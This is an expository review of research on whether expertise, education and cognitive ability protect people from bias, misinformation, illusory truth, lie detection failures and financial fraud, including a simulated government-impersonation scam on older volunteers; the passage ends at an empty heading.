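Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) asked professional philosophers and other people about famous moral problems, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, or diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The order of the cases changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them may have been finding principles to fit their biased judgements. In a 2015 follow-up,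 the effects persisted among specialists in ethics, and among philosophers whom the researchers had encouraged to reflect before answering.

Training seems to protect against some biases. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) tested 167 American federal magistrate judges and found them about as prone as other people to anchoring and hindsight bias, but somewhat less prone to framing effects and to neglecting base rates.

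### Claims to impossible knowledge

Feeling like an expert can also lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked people how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, including some the researchers had made up, such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim to know the invented terms, whatever their actual knowledge. Similarly, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about biology claimed to know invented biological terms. Warning participants that some terms were fake didn't remove the link.

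The researchers also gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable. These people then claimed to recognise more places that didn't exist. This suggests that the feeling of expertise itself leads people to claim knowledge they can't have.

A swindler could exploit this with made-up jargon, since a listener who feels expert may accept a term that a beginner would ask about. But people risk nothing by claiming to know a term in a questionnaire, and feeling knowledgeable didn't predict fraud losses in the survey by Kim and colleagues.

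### When practice and training help

Practice with quick, clear feedback may reduce biases more than general expertise does. The economist John List (2003) gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Since he handed them out at random, about half of the people should have wanted to swap. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did, because people tend to overvalue what they already own. Close to half of the professional dealers swapped, and dealers lose money when they get attached to their stock. Judges and doctors get less feedback of this kind, because they rarely find out what they would have decided if someone had worded the question differently.

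Training can also reduce particular biases. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people either play a computer game that gave them personal feedback on their biases or watch a video explaining them. The game reduced the biases it covered by about a third immediately, and the reduction was still about a quarter when people were tested at least two months later. The video had a smaller effect. The bias blind spot was among the biases that shrank.

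Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether this kind of training works when nobody mentions bias. All 290 graduate students worked on an unannounced business case about whether to go ahead with a risky race, but some happened to have the training before it and the others afterwards. Students who were already trained were 29 percent less likely to choose the worse option that fitted their initial assumption. The case was a classroom exercise, and no one in it was trying to deceive them.

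## Who believes false news and conspiracy theories?

The students in that business case had to overcome only their own assumptions, but readers of false news also face claims that someone made up. Psychologists usually study how people judge such claims by showing them true and false headlines and asking which are true.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw data from 31 of these experiments, all in the United States, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements. Participants judged about 68 percent of headlines correctly and did about equally well on true and false ones. Using the raw data, the researchers could estimate separately how each trait related to discrimination (telling true headlines from false ones) and to response bias (leaning towards one answer).

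| | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|
| More analytic thinking | +0.66 | −0.19, towards "false" |
| Older age | +0.38 | −0.19, towards "false" |
| More education | +0.07, not clearly above zero | +0.10, towards "true" |
| Headline suits the reader's politics | +0.10, not clearly above zero | +0.29, towards "true" |
| Reader finds the headline familiar | +0.16, not clearly above zero | +1.03, towards "true" |

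The discrimination column gives differences in d', which averaged 1.19. The first four rows compare trait values one standard deviation below average with values one standard deviation above. The last row compares unfamiliar headlines with familiar ones. Positive bias values mean a leaning towards "true", the opposite of the convention for c.

Highly analytic people judged about ten more headlines in every hundred correctly than people with low analytic thinking. The gap between more and less educated people was only about one in a hundred. More educated people were also slightly more likely to call headlines true. The estimates imply that they believed four or five more of every hundred true headlines and about two more of every hundred false ones.

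Older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even though other research has found that they share more false news. Sultan and colleagues suggest that knowledge built up over a lifetime may help them, but warn that older people who take part in online studies are probably more familiar with the internet than others their age.

### Why schooling seems to add so little

The statistical model also includes analytic thinking, so its estimate for education compares people with different amounts of schooling but the same score on the Cognitive Reflection Test. If university makes people more reflective, and reflection helps them spot false news, that benefit appears in the row for analytic thinking. The small estimate for education therefore means that schooling adds little beyond reflection. *Educated but easily fooled?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press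 release for the study, goes further and claims that educated people are just as likely as others to fall for misinformation.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Eight of the 31 experiments didn't include the Cognitive Reflection Test, so the researchers assigned everyone in them an average score. The effect of schooling couldn't be separated from that of reflection in those experiments, yet the overall estimate for education was still close to zero.

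The measure of education was also crude, with only three levels (secondary, undergraduate and graduate), so it treated someone who left school at 15 the same as someone who finished secondary school. Online panels may narrow the differences further, because people with little schooling who regularly answer surveys for money could be unusually practised at this kind of task. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had a d' 0.60 higher than those recruited through another panel, Lucid, a difference nearly as large as the one for analytic thinking.

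The link between education and believing false claims seems to be weak outside the United States too. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* reports surveys from Ireland, Mexico, Spain, Britain and the United States. In each country, the link between education and believing false claims about the virus was close to zero after adjusting for traits such as age and politics. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a review, found that no demographic group was consistently more susceptible and that the role of education varied with the claim and the setting.

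Education may also help little in these experiments because participants see only a headline, perhaps with a picture, and can't read the article or look anything up. Showing the name of the source raised d' by 0.44, which suggests that people make good use of extra information. But Sultan and colleagues also cite research in which even professors were swayed by objective-sounding language and official-looking websites, so a more realistic test might not favour the educated by much.

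Prior knowledge probably also affects who believes false news. Judging a headline about a vaccine or a senator often depends on knowing something about vaccines or senators, which an engineering degree doesn't teach. This would fit the view that expertise protects people mainly in their own field, but the pooled experiments can't test it because they recorded how much schooling people had, not what they studied.

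It is less clear why analytic thinking helps. Sultan and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly what the Cognitive Reflection Test measures. High scorers may put in more effort, override their first impressions, or know better which clues to trust. The twin study described earlier suggests that the test largely measures general ability, so some of the benefit may come from intelligence.

### Headlines that suit one's own side

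People were more willing to believe headlines that suited their politics, whether the headlines were true or false. Conservatives and liberals also each rate false claims as more accurate when the claims come from their own side, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

More analytic people leaned more strongly towards headlines that fit their views, a pattern called motivated reflection. This resembles Kahan's motivated numeracy and is just as contested. Sultan and colleagues call the effect small, recommend caution, and note that studies with large representative samples did not find it.

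Even if the effect is real, analytic people still do better. The table below combines the estimates to show roughly what share of headlines an otherwise average participant would believe.

| Headline | Low analytic thinking | High analytic thinking |
|---|---|---|
| False, suits own side | 39% | 23% |
| False, suits the other side | 33% | 15% |
| True, suits own side | 73% | 80% |
| True, suits the other side | 64% | 66% |

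Highly analytic people are more partisan about true headlines, with a gap of 14 points between the two sides, compared with 9 for less analytic people. But they believe far fewer false headlines, whether or not the headlines favor their own side.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, measured 15 traits in two studies, one on political misinformation and one on misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking were better at telling true claims from false ones. Myside bias, the tendency to believe claims that favour one's own side, explained much of the variation in who believed false claims, but it had no robust link with any of the 15 traits. The lack of a link is reason to doubt that reflective people are much more biased towards their own side, but it also means that reflection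 doesn't remove the bias.

### Repetition

Familiarity had by far the largest effect on response bias, but the evidence for this in the pooled data is weak. Only six of the experiments asked about familiarity, and people may feel they have seen a headline before simply because it sounds plausible. To find out whether familiarity causes belief, researchers have to control what people see.

In a typical experiment, participants read a list of obscure statements and later judge the truth of a second list that mixes repeats with new statements. They tend to rate the repeats as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. People often treat ease as a sign of truth, which is somewhat reasonable because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But repeating a statement,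 or printing it in a colour that stands out from the background, also makes it easier to process.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised its truth ratings by about 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The effect varied a lot between studies, and repetition did not reliably raise ratings of extremely implausible statements. A higher rating also doesn't necessarily mean that people were convinced the statement was true.

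Repeating a false statement can make people more likely to believe it, even when they know the correct answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* by having participants rate statements and then testing what they knew. Researchers had generally assumed that knowledge protects people from this effect, so that repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" would not persuade anyone who knew it was false. Participants seem to have relied on how easy a repeated statement felt to process, without always consulting their memory. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* later found the same effect when people who accepted climate science read repeated claims against it.

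Intelligence could plausibly strengthen or weaken the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe statements more when they are repeated. A better memory should leave a stronger trace of the first reading and so make the repeat feel easier, while a habit of checking intuitions should make people distrust that feeling. *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences*, by De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, reports seven studies with 2,196 participants in total. In the first, students took a 12-minute intelligence test and read 20 trivia statements, then judged a mixture of old and new statements about a week later. Other studies tested vocabulary or cognitive reflection, and the last used political headlines. The effect appeared in all seven, but no measure of ability or thinking style consistently predicted its size.

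The three studies with ability tests had only 606 participants in total, so they could have missed a weak link. Still, a newer replication, *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, had similar results. More reflective participants gave lower truth ratings overall, but reflection did not significantly change the effect of repetition.

What people do when they first read a claim seems to matter more than how clever they are. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect shrank or vanished when people had to judge a statement's accuracy on first reading, or when the statement was explicitly labelled false. Reflective people could make that judgement unprompted, but the results suggest they mostly don't.

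### Conspiracy theories and profound nonsense

Education is more clearly linked to belief in conspiracy theories than to belief in false headlines. Jan-Willem van Prooijen reported in 2017 that more educated people in the Netherlands were less likely to believe conspiracy theories. This seemed to be partly because they thought more analytically, and partly because they felt less powerless and were less drawn to simple solutions to complicated problems. Education may therefore also help in ways that have little to do with reasoning.

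Reflective thinking is consistently but weakly associated with lower belief in conspiracy theories. A 2022 meta-analysis by Yelbuz, Madan and Alper found a correlation of about −0.19 between reflective thinking and conspiracy belief. If people were split in half on each measure, a correlation of that size would put about 44 percent of the more reflective half in the half that believed more in conspiracy theories.

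Like fraud surveys, scales of conspiracy belief can't separate good judgement from general distrust, because they mostly list unproven or false theories. Hubeny and colleagues had participants judge true claims as well as false ones, which helps separate the two. People with a strong conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to see secret plots behind events, were worse at telling true claims from false ones, and not simply because they believed too much or too little. But Costello and colleagues' AI conversations showed that many of them can still respond to evidence.

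Related studies ask participants to rate how profound they find meaningless statements, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Geraldy Sepúlveda-Páez and colleagues of 46 of these experiments, with more than 13,600 participants, mostly Canadian and American. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection tended to find the statements less profound. This was the strongest link with ability, and verbal intelligence and arithmetic had somewhat weaker links in the same direction. People who found the statements profound were also more likely to believe in conspiracy theories and the paranormal, and to trust their intuition.

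People who found nonsense statements profound also tended to find ordinary motivational quotations profound. Some of them may therefore have a bias towards giving high ratings, rather than being especially bad at recognising nonsense. But Hubeny and colleagues found that people who are receptive to nonsense statements are also worse at telling true claims from false ones, so this bias is unlikely to explain everything.

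### Misled witnesses

Cognitive ability protects people more consistently when they have seen an event for themselves and someone later misdescribes it. In experiments on this, participants watch a video or slideshow, perhaps of a thief carrying a spanner, and then read an account that mentions a screwdriver. When asked what they saw, many remember a screwdriver.

Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, reviewed nine studies of adults that reported 23 links between an ability and resistance to this effect. In 21, people with higher ability were significantly less likely to be misled. Eleven of the 23 came from one study of 436 people in China, so the evidence is less broad than it may appear from the count. In that study, the correlation with being misled was −0.35 for a test of abstract reasoning but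 only −0.13 for verbal intelligence. Results for cognitive reflection, the best predictor of judging headlines well, were mixed in the two studies that measured it.

People in the experiments can check a claim against their memory of the event. They go wrong if that memory is too faint to contradict the false detail, or if they forget which details they saw and which they read. A good working memory should help with both problems. Readers of false news usually haven't seen the events in the story, so they have to judge it by its plausibility, its source and what they already know.

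In a meta-analysis cited by Brassil and colleagues, people over 65 were more easily misled than younger adults about what they had witnessed. Older participants in the headline experiments, however, were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Memory tends to weaken in old age while general knowledge holds up, so people can get better at judging news even as they become less reliable witnesses.

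## Are trained professionals better at spotting lies?

Police officers, judges, psychologists and customs officers often have to decide whether to believe strangers, so they should be good at spotting lies if practice makes people good at it. A customs officer usually has only a traveller's words and manner to go on, whereas a witness to an event can check a false detail against memory.

In the standard test of how well people spot lies, psychologists film speakers lying or telling the truth, for example about their opinions or about whether they took some money, and show the clips to observers. In a typical study, about 40 observers watch 16 clips, each just under a minute long, and say whether each statement is true or a lie. Half of the statements are usually lies, so someone who guesses will be right about 50 percent of the time.

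*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of experiments in which observers, 24,483 in total, judged whether strangers were lying. On average, they judged 54 percent of statements correctly, recognising 61 percent of the true statements but only 47 percent of the lies. Their average d', a measure of how well people tell true from false, was 0.24, compared with 1.19 in the pooled experiments on news headlines. People probably do better with headlines because they can compare them with what they know about the world, while the observers knew nothing about the strangers they were judging.

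Watching the speaker seems to help very little in spotting lies. Observers who saw a video without sound were correct about 50.5 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. In experiments that compared the formats directly, people who only read a transcript did about as well as people who could see and hear the speaker.

### Police officers, judges and psychologists

In 19 of the studies, experts and other people judged the same statements, and the experts did no better. The experts included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. Across all the studies, experts believed 52 percent of statements and other people believed 56 percent. Their work may have made the experts more suspicious without making them better at telling lies from truths.

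Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer reached a similar conclusion in 2006 from 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Law enforcement professionals, a group that included judges, were right 55.5 percent of the time, and students 54.2 percent. Psychologists did not do reliably better than students either. The table shows how accuracy related to other traits.

| Trait | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
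| Confidence in one's judgement | 0.05 |
| Education | 0.03 |
| Age | −0.03 |
| Years of experience (law enforcement only) | −0.08 |

All four correlations are close to zero, so a detective who feels sure a suspect is lying is hardly more likely to be right than one who has doubts, and a veteran is no more likely to be right than a recruit.

Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) tested police investigators and students on a task closer to police work, judging whether confessions were true. Ten prison inmates each confessed to a crime, and half of the confessions were made up. The students were generally more accurate than the investigators, who were more confident and more inclined to believe that the inmates were guilty. When the researchers told a second group of participants that half of the confessions were false, the investigators were no longer biased towards guilt, but they were neither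 more accurate nor less confident.

A few professional groups have done better. In a 1991 study by Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan, US Secret Service agents were right 64 percent of the time and students 53 percent. *A Few Can Catch a Liar* reports high accuracy in two law enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists, all with a special interest or skill in deception. Bond and DePaulo think such results are mostly luck, because they come from tests with few statements. On a ten-statement test, someone who is right 54 percent of the time has about a one in four chance of getting seven or more right. A whole group is much less likely to be that lucky, though, so some of these groups may have a real advantage.

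In 2008 the same researchers looked for people with a special talent for spotting lies, using results from 19,801 observers. The observers' scores varied no more than chance would produce, so people with such a talent are very rare, if they exist. The speakers differed far more in how honest they seemed, whether or not they were lying. Someone who looks and sounds honest could therefore fool both experts and beginners.

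### Why watching people doesn't work

Observers may fail because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars don't give off strong ones. Studies of actual liars have found no link between lying and avoiding eye contact, though people around the world believe there is one. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that about three quarters had no reliable connection with it and most of the others were weak. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared the two explanations in a series of meta-analyses and concluded that the weakness of the signs matters more.

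Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond estimated how accurately anyone could detect lies by using the signs of lying perfectly. They pooled studies in which a statistical formula combined several signs, including what the speakers said and how they said it. On average, the formulas classified 67 percent of statements correctly. Even an ideal observer would therefore misjudge about a third of statements, and no human can weigh so many signs as consistently as a formula.

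Training has a limited effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 55 studies by Valerie Hauch and colleagues found that trained people caught somewhat more lies but didn't get better at recognising true statements. Training worked best when it taught people to pay attention to what speakers said rather than to their gestures or tone of voice.

### Does intelligence help people read others?

Intelligence helps a little with reading people in general. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, pooled 38 samples with 2,988 participants who had taken both a test of intelligence or academic achievement and a test of judging strangers. In the second kind of test, people might name the emotion in a photograph or say what someone in a short clip meant. The average correlation between scores on the two kinds of test was 0.19.

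With a correlation of that size, about 56 percent of people with above-median intelligence would also be above the median at reading others, compared with 50 percent if there were no link. The advantage is small, and many very intelligent people read others poorly.

The result is also weak evidence about lie detection. Only one of the 38 samples, with 100 people, tested it, and the correlation of 0.14 in that sample could easily have been due to chance. Lie detection may also be a different skill from reading emotions, since most people who show an emotion don't mind others recognising it, but liars are trying not to be found out. The National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, concludes from the lie-detection research that intelligence doesn't affect the results much.

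### Why people believe by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that doesn't make sense, a fact that contradicts it, or a warning from someone else. Lie-detection experiments ask people to look for lies, so they probably understate how trusting people are in ordinary life.

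Levine considers the habit sensible because most communication is honest, though it leaves people open to an occasional lie. Suppose an observer believes 80 percent of honest statements and catches 40 percent of lies. As with true and false headlines, the share judged correctly depends on the mix:

half are lies: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

one in twenty is a lie: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%

Observers can be right more often without being any better at telling lies from truths if they hear more honest statements, which are easier to judge correctly. When 95 percent of statements are honest, someone who believed everything would be right 95 percent of the time.

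Suspicion also does harm when lies are rare. If this observer heard 1,000 statements, 50 of them lies, they would catch 20 of the lies but also disbelieve 190 honest statements. Fewer than one in ten of their accusations would be right, and treating friends and colleagues this way would soon damage those relationships.

Judging most statements correctly doesn't necessarily protect people from deception. If 95 percent of what people hear is true, someone who believes everything is right 95 percent of the time but misses every lie, and one of those lies might cost them their savings. Bond and DePaulo also point out that liars who can choose where to lie should choose places where people are most trusting.

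The arithmetic assumes that the observer is equally trusting no matter how many lies there are. *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park Levine* (2015) disputes this, arguing that people's suspicions change during a conversation as the other person becomes more or less deceptive. If so, people may adapt to a dishonest setting better than the formula predicts.

### Are the experiments too easy to dismiss?

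Critics object that laboratory lies are trivial. The psychologist Aldert Vrij said in Science News' *Deception Detection*, "People are very good liars when nothing is at stake." A student who lies about a film, for example, has little reason to feel afraid or guilty, and so may show no signs of lying.

Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have also studied murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies in criminal interrogations, and that accuracy hardly changed. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, lies were slightly easier to spot when the speakers cared more, but comparisons across all the studies showed no such advantage. Speakers with a strong reason to seem honest tended to look less honest even when they were telling the truth, so high stakes can make an innocent person look guilty.

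*The truth about lies* (2010) describes an experiment by Vrij and Samantha Mann that used lies with very high stakes. Police officers watched clips of people appealing to the public for help over missing or murdered relatives, some of whom the speakers had killed. The officers did no better than chance at spotting the lies.

Other results are more favourable to the police. In 2004 Mann, Vrij and Ray Bull showed 99 British officers clips from real interviews with suspects, and the officers were right about 65 percent of the time. This suggests that lies in genuine interviews may be easier to spot. But the researchers didn't test members of the public on the same clips, so it's unclear whether police training made the difference.

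A second objection is that professionals question people as well as watching them, compare the answers and go back over anything that seems odd. Talking to a liar isn't enough, since Bond and DePaulo found that people who talked to the speaker were no better at spotting lies than onlookers, and were more likely to believe the speaker. But most of these people were not skilled questioners, and they usually knew little about the subject of the lie.

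### Asking the right questions

In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, 33 students took a difficult quiz with cash prizes. Each worked with a partner who was secretly helping the researchers, and each had a chance to cheat when the experimenter left the room. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, four students cheated. An expert interrogator who trained police and military staff then questioned each student for about four minutes and correctly judged whether each one had cheated.

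Because so few students cheated, the expert could have been right about 88 percent of them by believing everyone. His result alone is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The researchers then repeated the experiment with five other experts, who were right in about 98 percent of 89 interviews.

Ordinary students also did well when they watched recordings of the interviews, judging 79 percent of the first expert's interviews correctly and 94 percent of a sample of the later ones. Because the students had no training, the experts' advantage must have come largely from asking questions that led liars to give themselves away, rather than from being better at spotting nervous behaviour. The experts also knew exactly how an interviewee could have cheated, which an investigator of a complicated fraud may not know.

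Interviewers can spot lies more accurately if they hold back their evidence at first. In 2006 Maria Hartwig and colleagues had 82 Swedish police trainees each interview a student about a staged theft. The trainees had some evidence against every suspect, including the innocent ones. Half of the trainees had learned to ask about the suspect's movements before revealing what they knew. Guilty suspects tended to avoid or deny facts that the evidence could prove, while innocent suspects tended to mention them freely. The trainees who had learned the technique judged about 85 percent of suspects correctly, and the others about 56 percent.

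Knowing the background to a statement helps people spot lies even when they can't ask questions. J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw gave some observers relevant facts about the situation a speaker was describing and gave others none. Across several experiments published in 2010, the informed observers were right 75 percent of the time and the uninformed ones 57 percent.

Knowledge of the facts therefore helps people catch lies much more than skill at reading faces and gestures. This supports the view that expertise protects people mainly inside their own field. An accountant has no special ability to read a client's face, but may know that the profits the client claims are impossible, or which bank statement would disprove them.

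Most people also seem to discover lies this way in ordinary life. Bond and DePaulo cite a study in which people described how they found out that someone had lied to them. They rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. More often they learned the truth from physical evidence or other people, sometimes weeks or months later.

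## Who loses money to fraud?

Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $12.5 billion in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by AARP. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). The two sets of data overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice.

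Investment fraud costs victims the most. The FBI puts losses at $8.6 billion, against $2.1 billion for fake technical support, $929 million for romance scams and $797.9 million for government impersonation. But impostor scams are the most common complaint, making up nearly one in three fraud reports to the FTC. An FTC official quoted by The Daily Hodl (2026) said that reported losses have grown largely because more people report losing $100,000 or more. Only people who have that much can lose it, so the totals partly reflect how much money the victims had.

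Most victims never report fraud. The FTC has estimated that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* reports that law enforcement agencies think only 2 to 6.7 percent of victims report their losses. Dividing the $12.5 billion reported in 2024 by 6.7 percent gives about $187 billion, close to the FTC's figure. That calculation assumes that someone who lost $100,000 is no more likely to report it than someone who lost $50. If people report large losses more often, the true total is much smaller.

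### What surveys can count

Surveys reach victims who never complained, but they miss people who don't know they were cheated or won't admit it. The results also depend on how the questions are worded. The Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of Americans aged 50 and over, used to ask whether people had been victims of fraud in the past five years, and 5 to 6 percent said yes. In *Financial Fraud among Older Americans*, DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2018) asked 1,268 of its participants more specific questions. They counted 4.9 percent as victims of investment fraud, and 4.3 percent had paid to collect a supposed prize. In addition, 29.5 percent said that someone had used, or tried to use, one of their accounts without permission.

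Specific questions may help people remember, but they can also lead to counting people who weren't deceived. More than half of the investment-fraud group had invested after a seminar with a free meal, and some may have bought an ordinary annuity or timeshare. Only 1.0 percent of the whole sample said they had put money into a fraudulent investment. The accounts question has a different problem, because a thief can use a stolen card number without fooling its owner.

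### When memory and reasoning decline

The Rush Memory and Aging Project, run by Rush University in Chicago, tests its elderly volunteers' memory and reasoning every year, so researchers can see what happens when a person's ability declines. This is a different question from whether people who were always clever are safer from fraud.

Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, studied 420 volunteers without dementia, using an average of five and a half years of cognitive test scores. They then gave the volunteers a short questionnaire about habits that might help a scammer, such as feeling obliged to answer the phone to strangers. Those whose abilities had declined faster gave riskier answers. A decline one standard deviation faster than average had about the same effect as being five years older, and the pattern held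 among the 334 people with no diagnosable impairment. Education made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and cognition. People who started with higher ability gave somewhat safer answers, but that link fell just short of statistical significance.

People can give risky answers to a questionnaire without losing money to fraud, though. In *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud among Older Americans*, Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2014) asked 211 Rush volunteers whose cognitive scores had fallen whether they had recently been victims of fraud. A decline one standard deviation steeper was associated with 33 percent higher odds of having been a victim. But only 21 of the 211 were victims, and the result was significant only at the 10 percent level, so it could easily be due to chance. Older volunteers gave riskier answers on the questionnaire but reported less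 fraud. Gamble and colleagues suggest that they may be less aware of having been cheated, or less willing to say so.

DeLiema and colleagues used cognitive scores that participants in the Health and Retirement Study received in 2010, before most of the frauds they were asked about in 2016. People with higher scores were no less likely to report any of the frauds. This doesn't contradict the Rush results, because a single score can't show whether someone's cognition is declining.

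Vulnerability to scams may also be an early sign of disease. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, a review, describes a six-year study in which older people with low awareness of scams were more likely to develop mild cognitive impairment later, even after researchers adjusted for their cognitive scores at the time.

People in cognitive decline may not notice that they need help with money. Gamble (2016), in *Challenges for Financial Decision Making at Older Ages*, reports that when Rush volunteers' cognitive scores fell, their general self-confidence fell too, but not their confidence in managing their finances. About half of those with a clear long-term decline had no help with financial decisions. This could leave people with slight difficulties in more danger than people with severe ones, whose relatives manage their money for them. *Practical judgment in aging* suggests something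 similar, but the differences in scam susceptibility between its groups were not statistically significant.

### A mock scam

In late 2021, Rush researchers and the FINRA Foundation ran a simulated scam on 644 of the volunteers, whose average age was 85.6, without warning them (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023, *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*). They invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and sent letters and emails about suspicious activity on the volunteers' Social Security and Medicare files. A live agent then phoned each person up to twice and asked whether they had requested a change.

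Just under a third of the volunteers, 203 people, answered a call or rang the number in the letter. The researchers counted 106 of them as taken in, because they raised no suspicion, confirmed details about their account or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Nearly three quarters of the 106 gave personal information. The other 97 were sceptical and gave no information. Those taken in made up 16.4 percent of all the volunteers and 52 percent of those who spoke to the agent.

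| | Never spoke to the agent | Spoke, but sceptical | Taken in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Average years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Financial literacy (out of 100) | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Lack of scam awareness (1 to 7) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Had reported being a fraud victim | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

Education made no significant difference. The sceptical group scored highest on financial literacy and cognition, but these differences were no longer significant once Yu and colleagues excluded people with dementia. Even then, the people who were taken in had the lowest awareness of scams. Knowing about scams seems to have helped more clearly than schooling or general ability, although groups of about 100 people are too small to rule out modest benefits from either.

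The last row suggests that surveys can miss victims of fraud. The people the agent fooled were no more likely than the others to have reported being victims. Some may have been lucky until then, but others had probably lost money without realising it or didn't want to admit it.

The experiment may understate the danger, since the agency was fictitious and the agent didn't apply the pressure a criminal would. But nobody asked for money, so it may also count too many people as taken in. Some of them might have just been polite and would have stopped if the caller had asked for a bank transfer.

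### Being too sure about money

Overconfidence is a popular explanation for why knowledgeable people fall for fraud. The best evidence for it comes from Gamble and colleagues, who asked 787 Rush volunteers nine questions about topics such as diversification and the effect of interest rates on bond prices. People rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3, and their overconfidence score was the sum of the ratings for their wrong answers.

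The 93 people who reported a recent fraud averaged 4.89 on overconfidence, and the rest averaged 4.08. A score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of being a victim by 26 percent, which would take a typical person's risk from about 12 percent to about 14 percent. Neither financial knowledge nor confidence predicted fraud by itself. When the researchers controlled for education, the link with overconfidence weakened and was significant only at the 10 percent level.

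Samanez-Larkin, Mottola and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Does Overconfidence Increase Financial Risk Taking in Older Age?*, which studied more than 1,200 people from the same cohort. They found that overconfident people were more willing to take financial risks, but found no consistent link between overconfidence and susceptibility to scams or being a victim of fraud.

The participants came from the same place and were of similar ages, so the samples probably don't explain much of the conflict. Differences in how the researchers measured overconfidence may explain more. Samanez-Larkin and colleagues subtracted each person's financial literacy from their confidence. The table below scores two invented people both ways. It puts knowledge and confidence on the same scale using the averages and standard deviations that Gamble and colleagues reported.

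| | Right answers | Confidence in each answer | Confidence in wrong answers, added up | Confidence minus knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and very sure | 8 of 9 | 3 | 3 (average is 4.2) | +0.5 |
| Badly informed and hesitant | 4 of 9 | 1 | 5 (average is 4.2) | −0.4 |

Adding up confidence ratings for wrong answers makes the hesitant person look more overconfident than average, because a little confidence in each of five mistakes produces a high total. Subtracting accuracy from confidence makes the same person look underconfident and the well-informed one overconfident. The first method therefore partly measures ignorance, so its link with fraud may reflect what people don't know as much as their opinion of themselves.

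DeLiema and colleagues also measured overconfidence by subtraction in their national sample, and found that it had no effect on any type of fraud. Together with the earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that feeling knowledgeable didn't predict losses, this makes it doubtful that overconfidence in general is a major cause of fraud. Being confidently wrong about what a swindler is selling could still be dangerous, but none of these studies tested that.

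Fraud can also change its victims, which makes it risky to infer why they were defrauded from what they are like afterwards. Gamble and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of doubling their income or losing a tenth of it. Before the fraud, 12 percent of 59 future victims said they would, compared with 20 percent of people who were never defrauded. Afterwards, 29 percent of the victims said they would, while the others hadn't changed. A researcher who met the victims only after the fraud might have concluded that a taste for risk had made them vulnerable to it.

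Some victims may lose more money by trying to win back what they lost. Hu, Andrade and Chen (2025) found in *Who's at Risk and Why?* that among 8,151 Chinese people aged 57 and over, earlier experience of fraud predicted more exposure to fraud, more victimisation and larger losses. This could equally be because swindlers return to people who have paid before.

### Educated and wealthy victims

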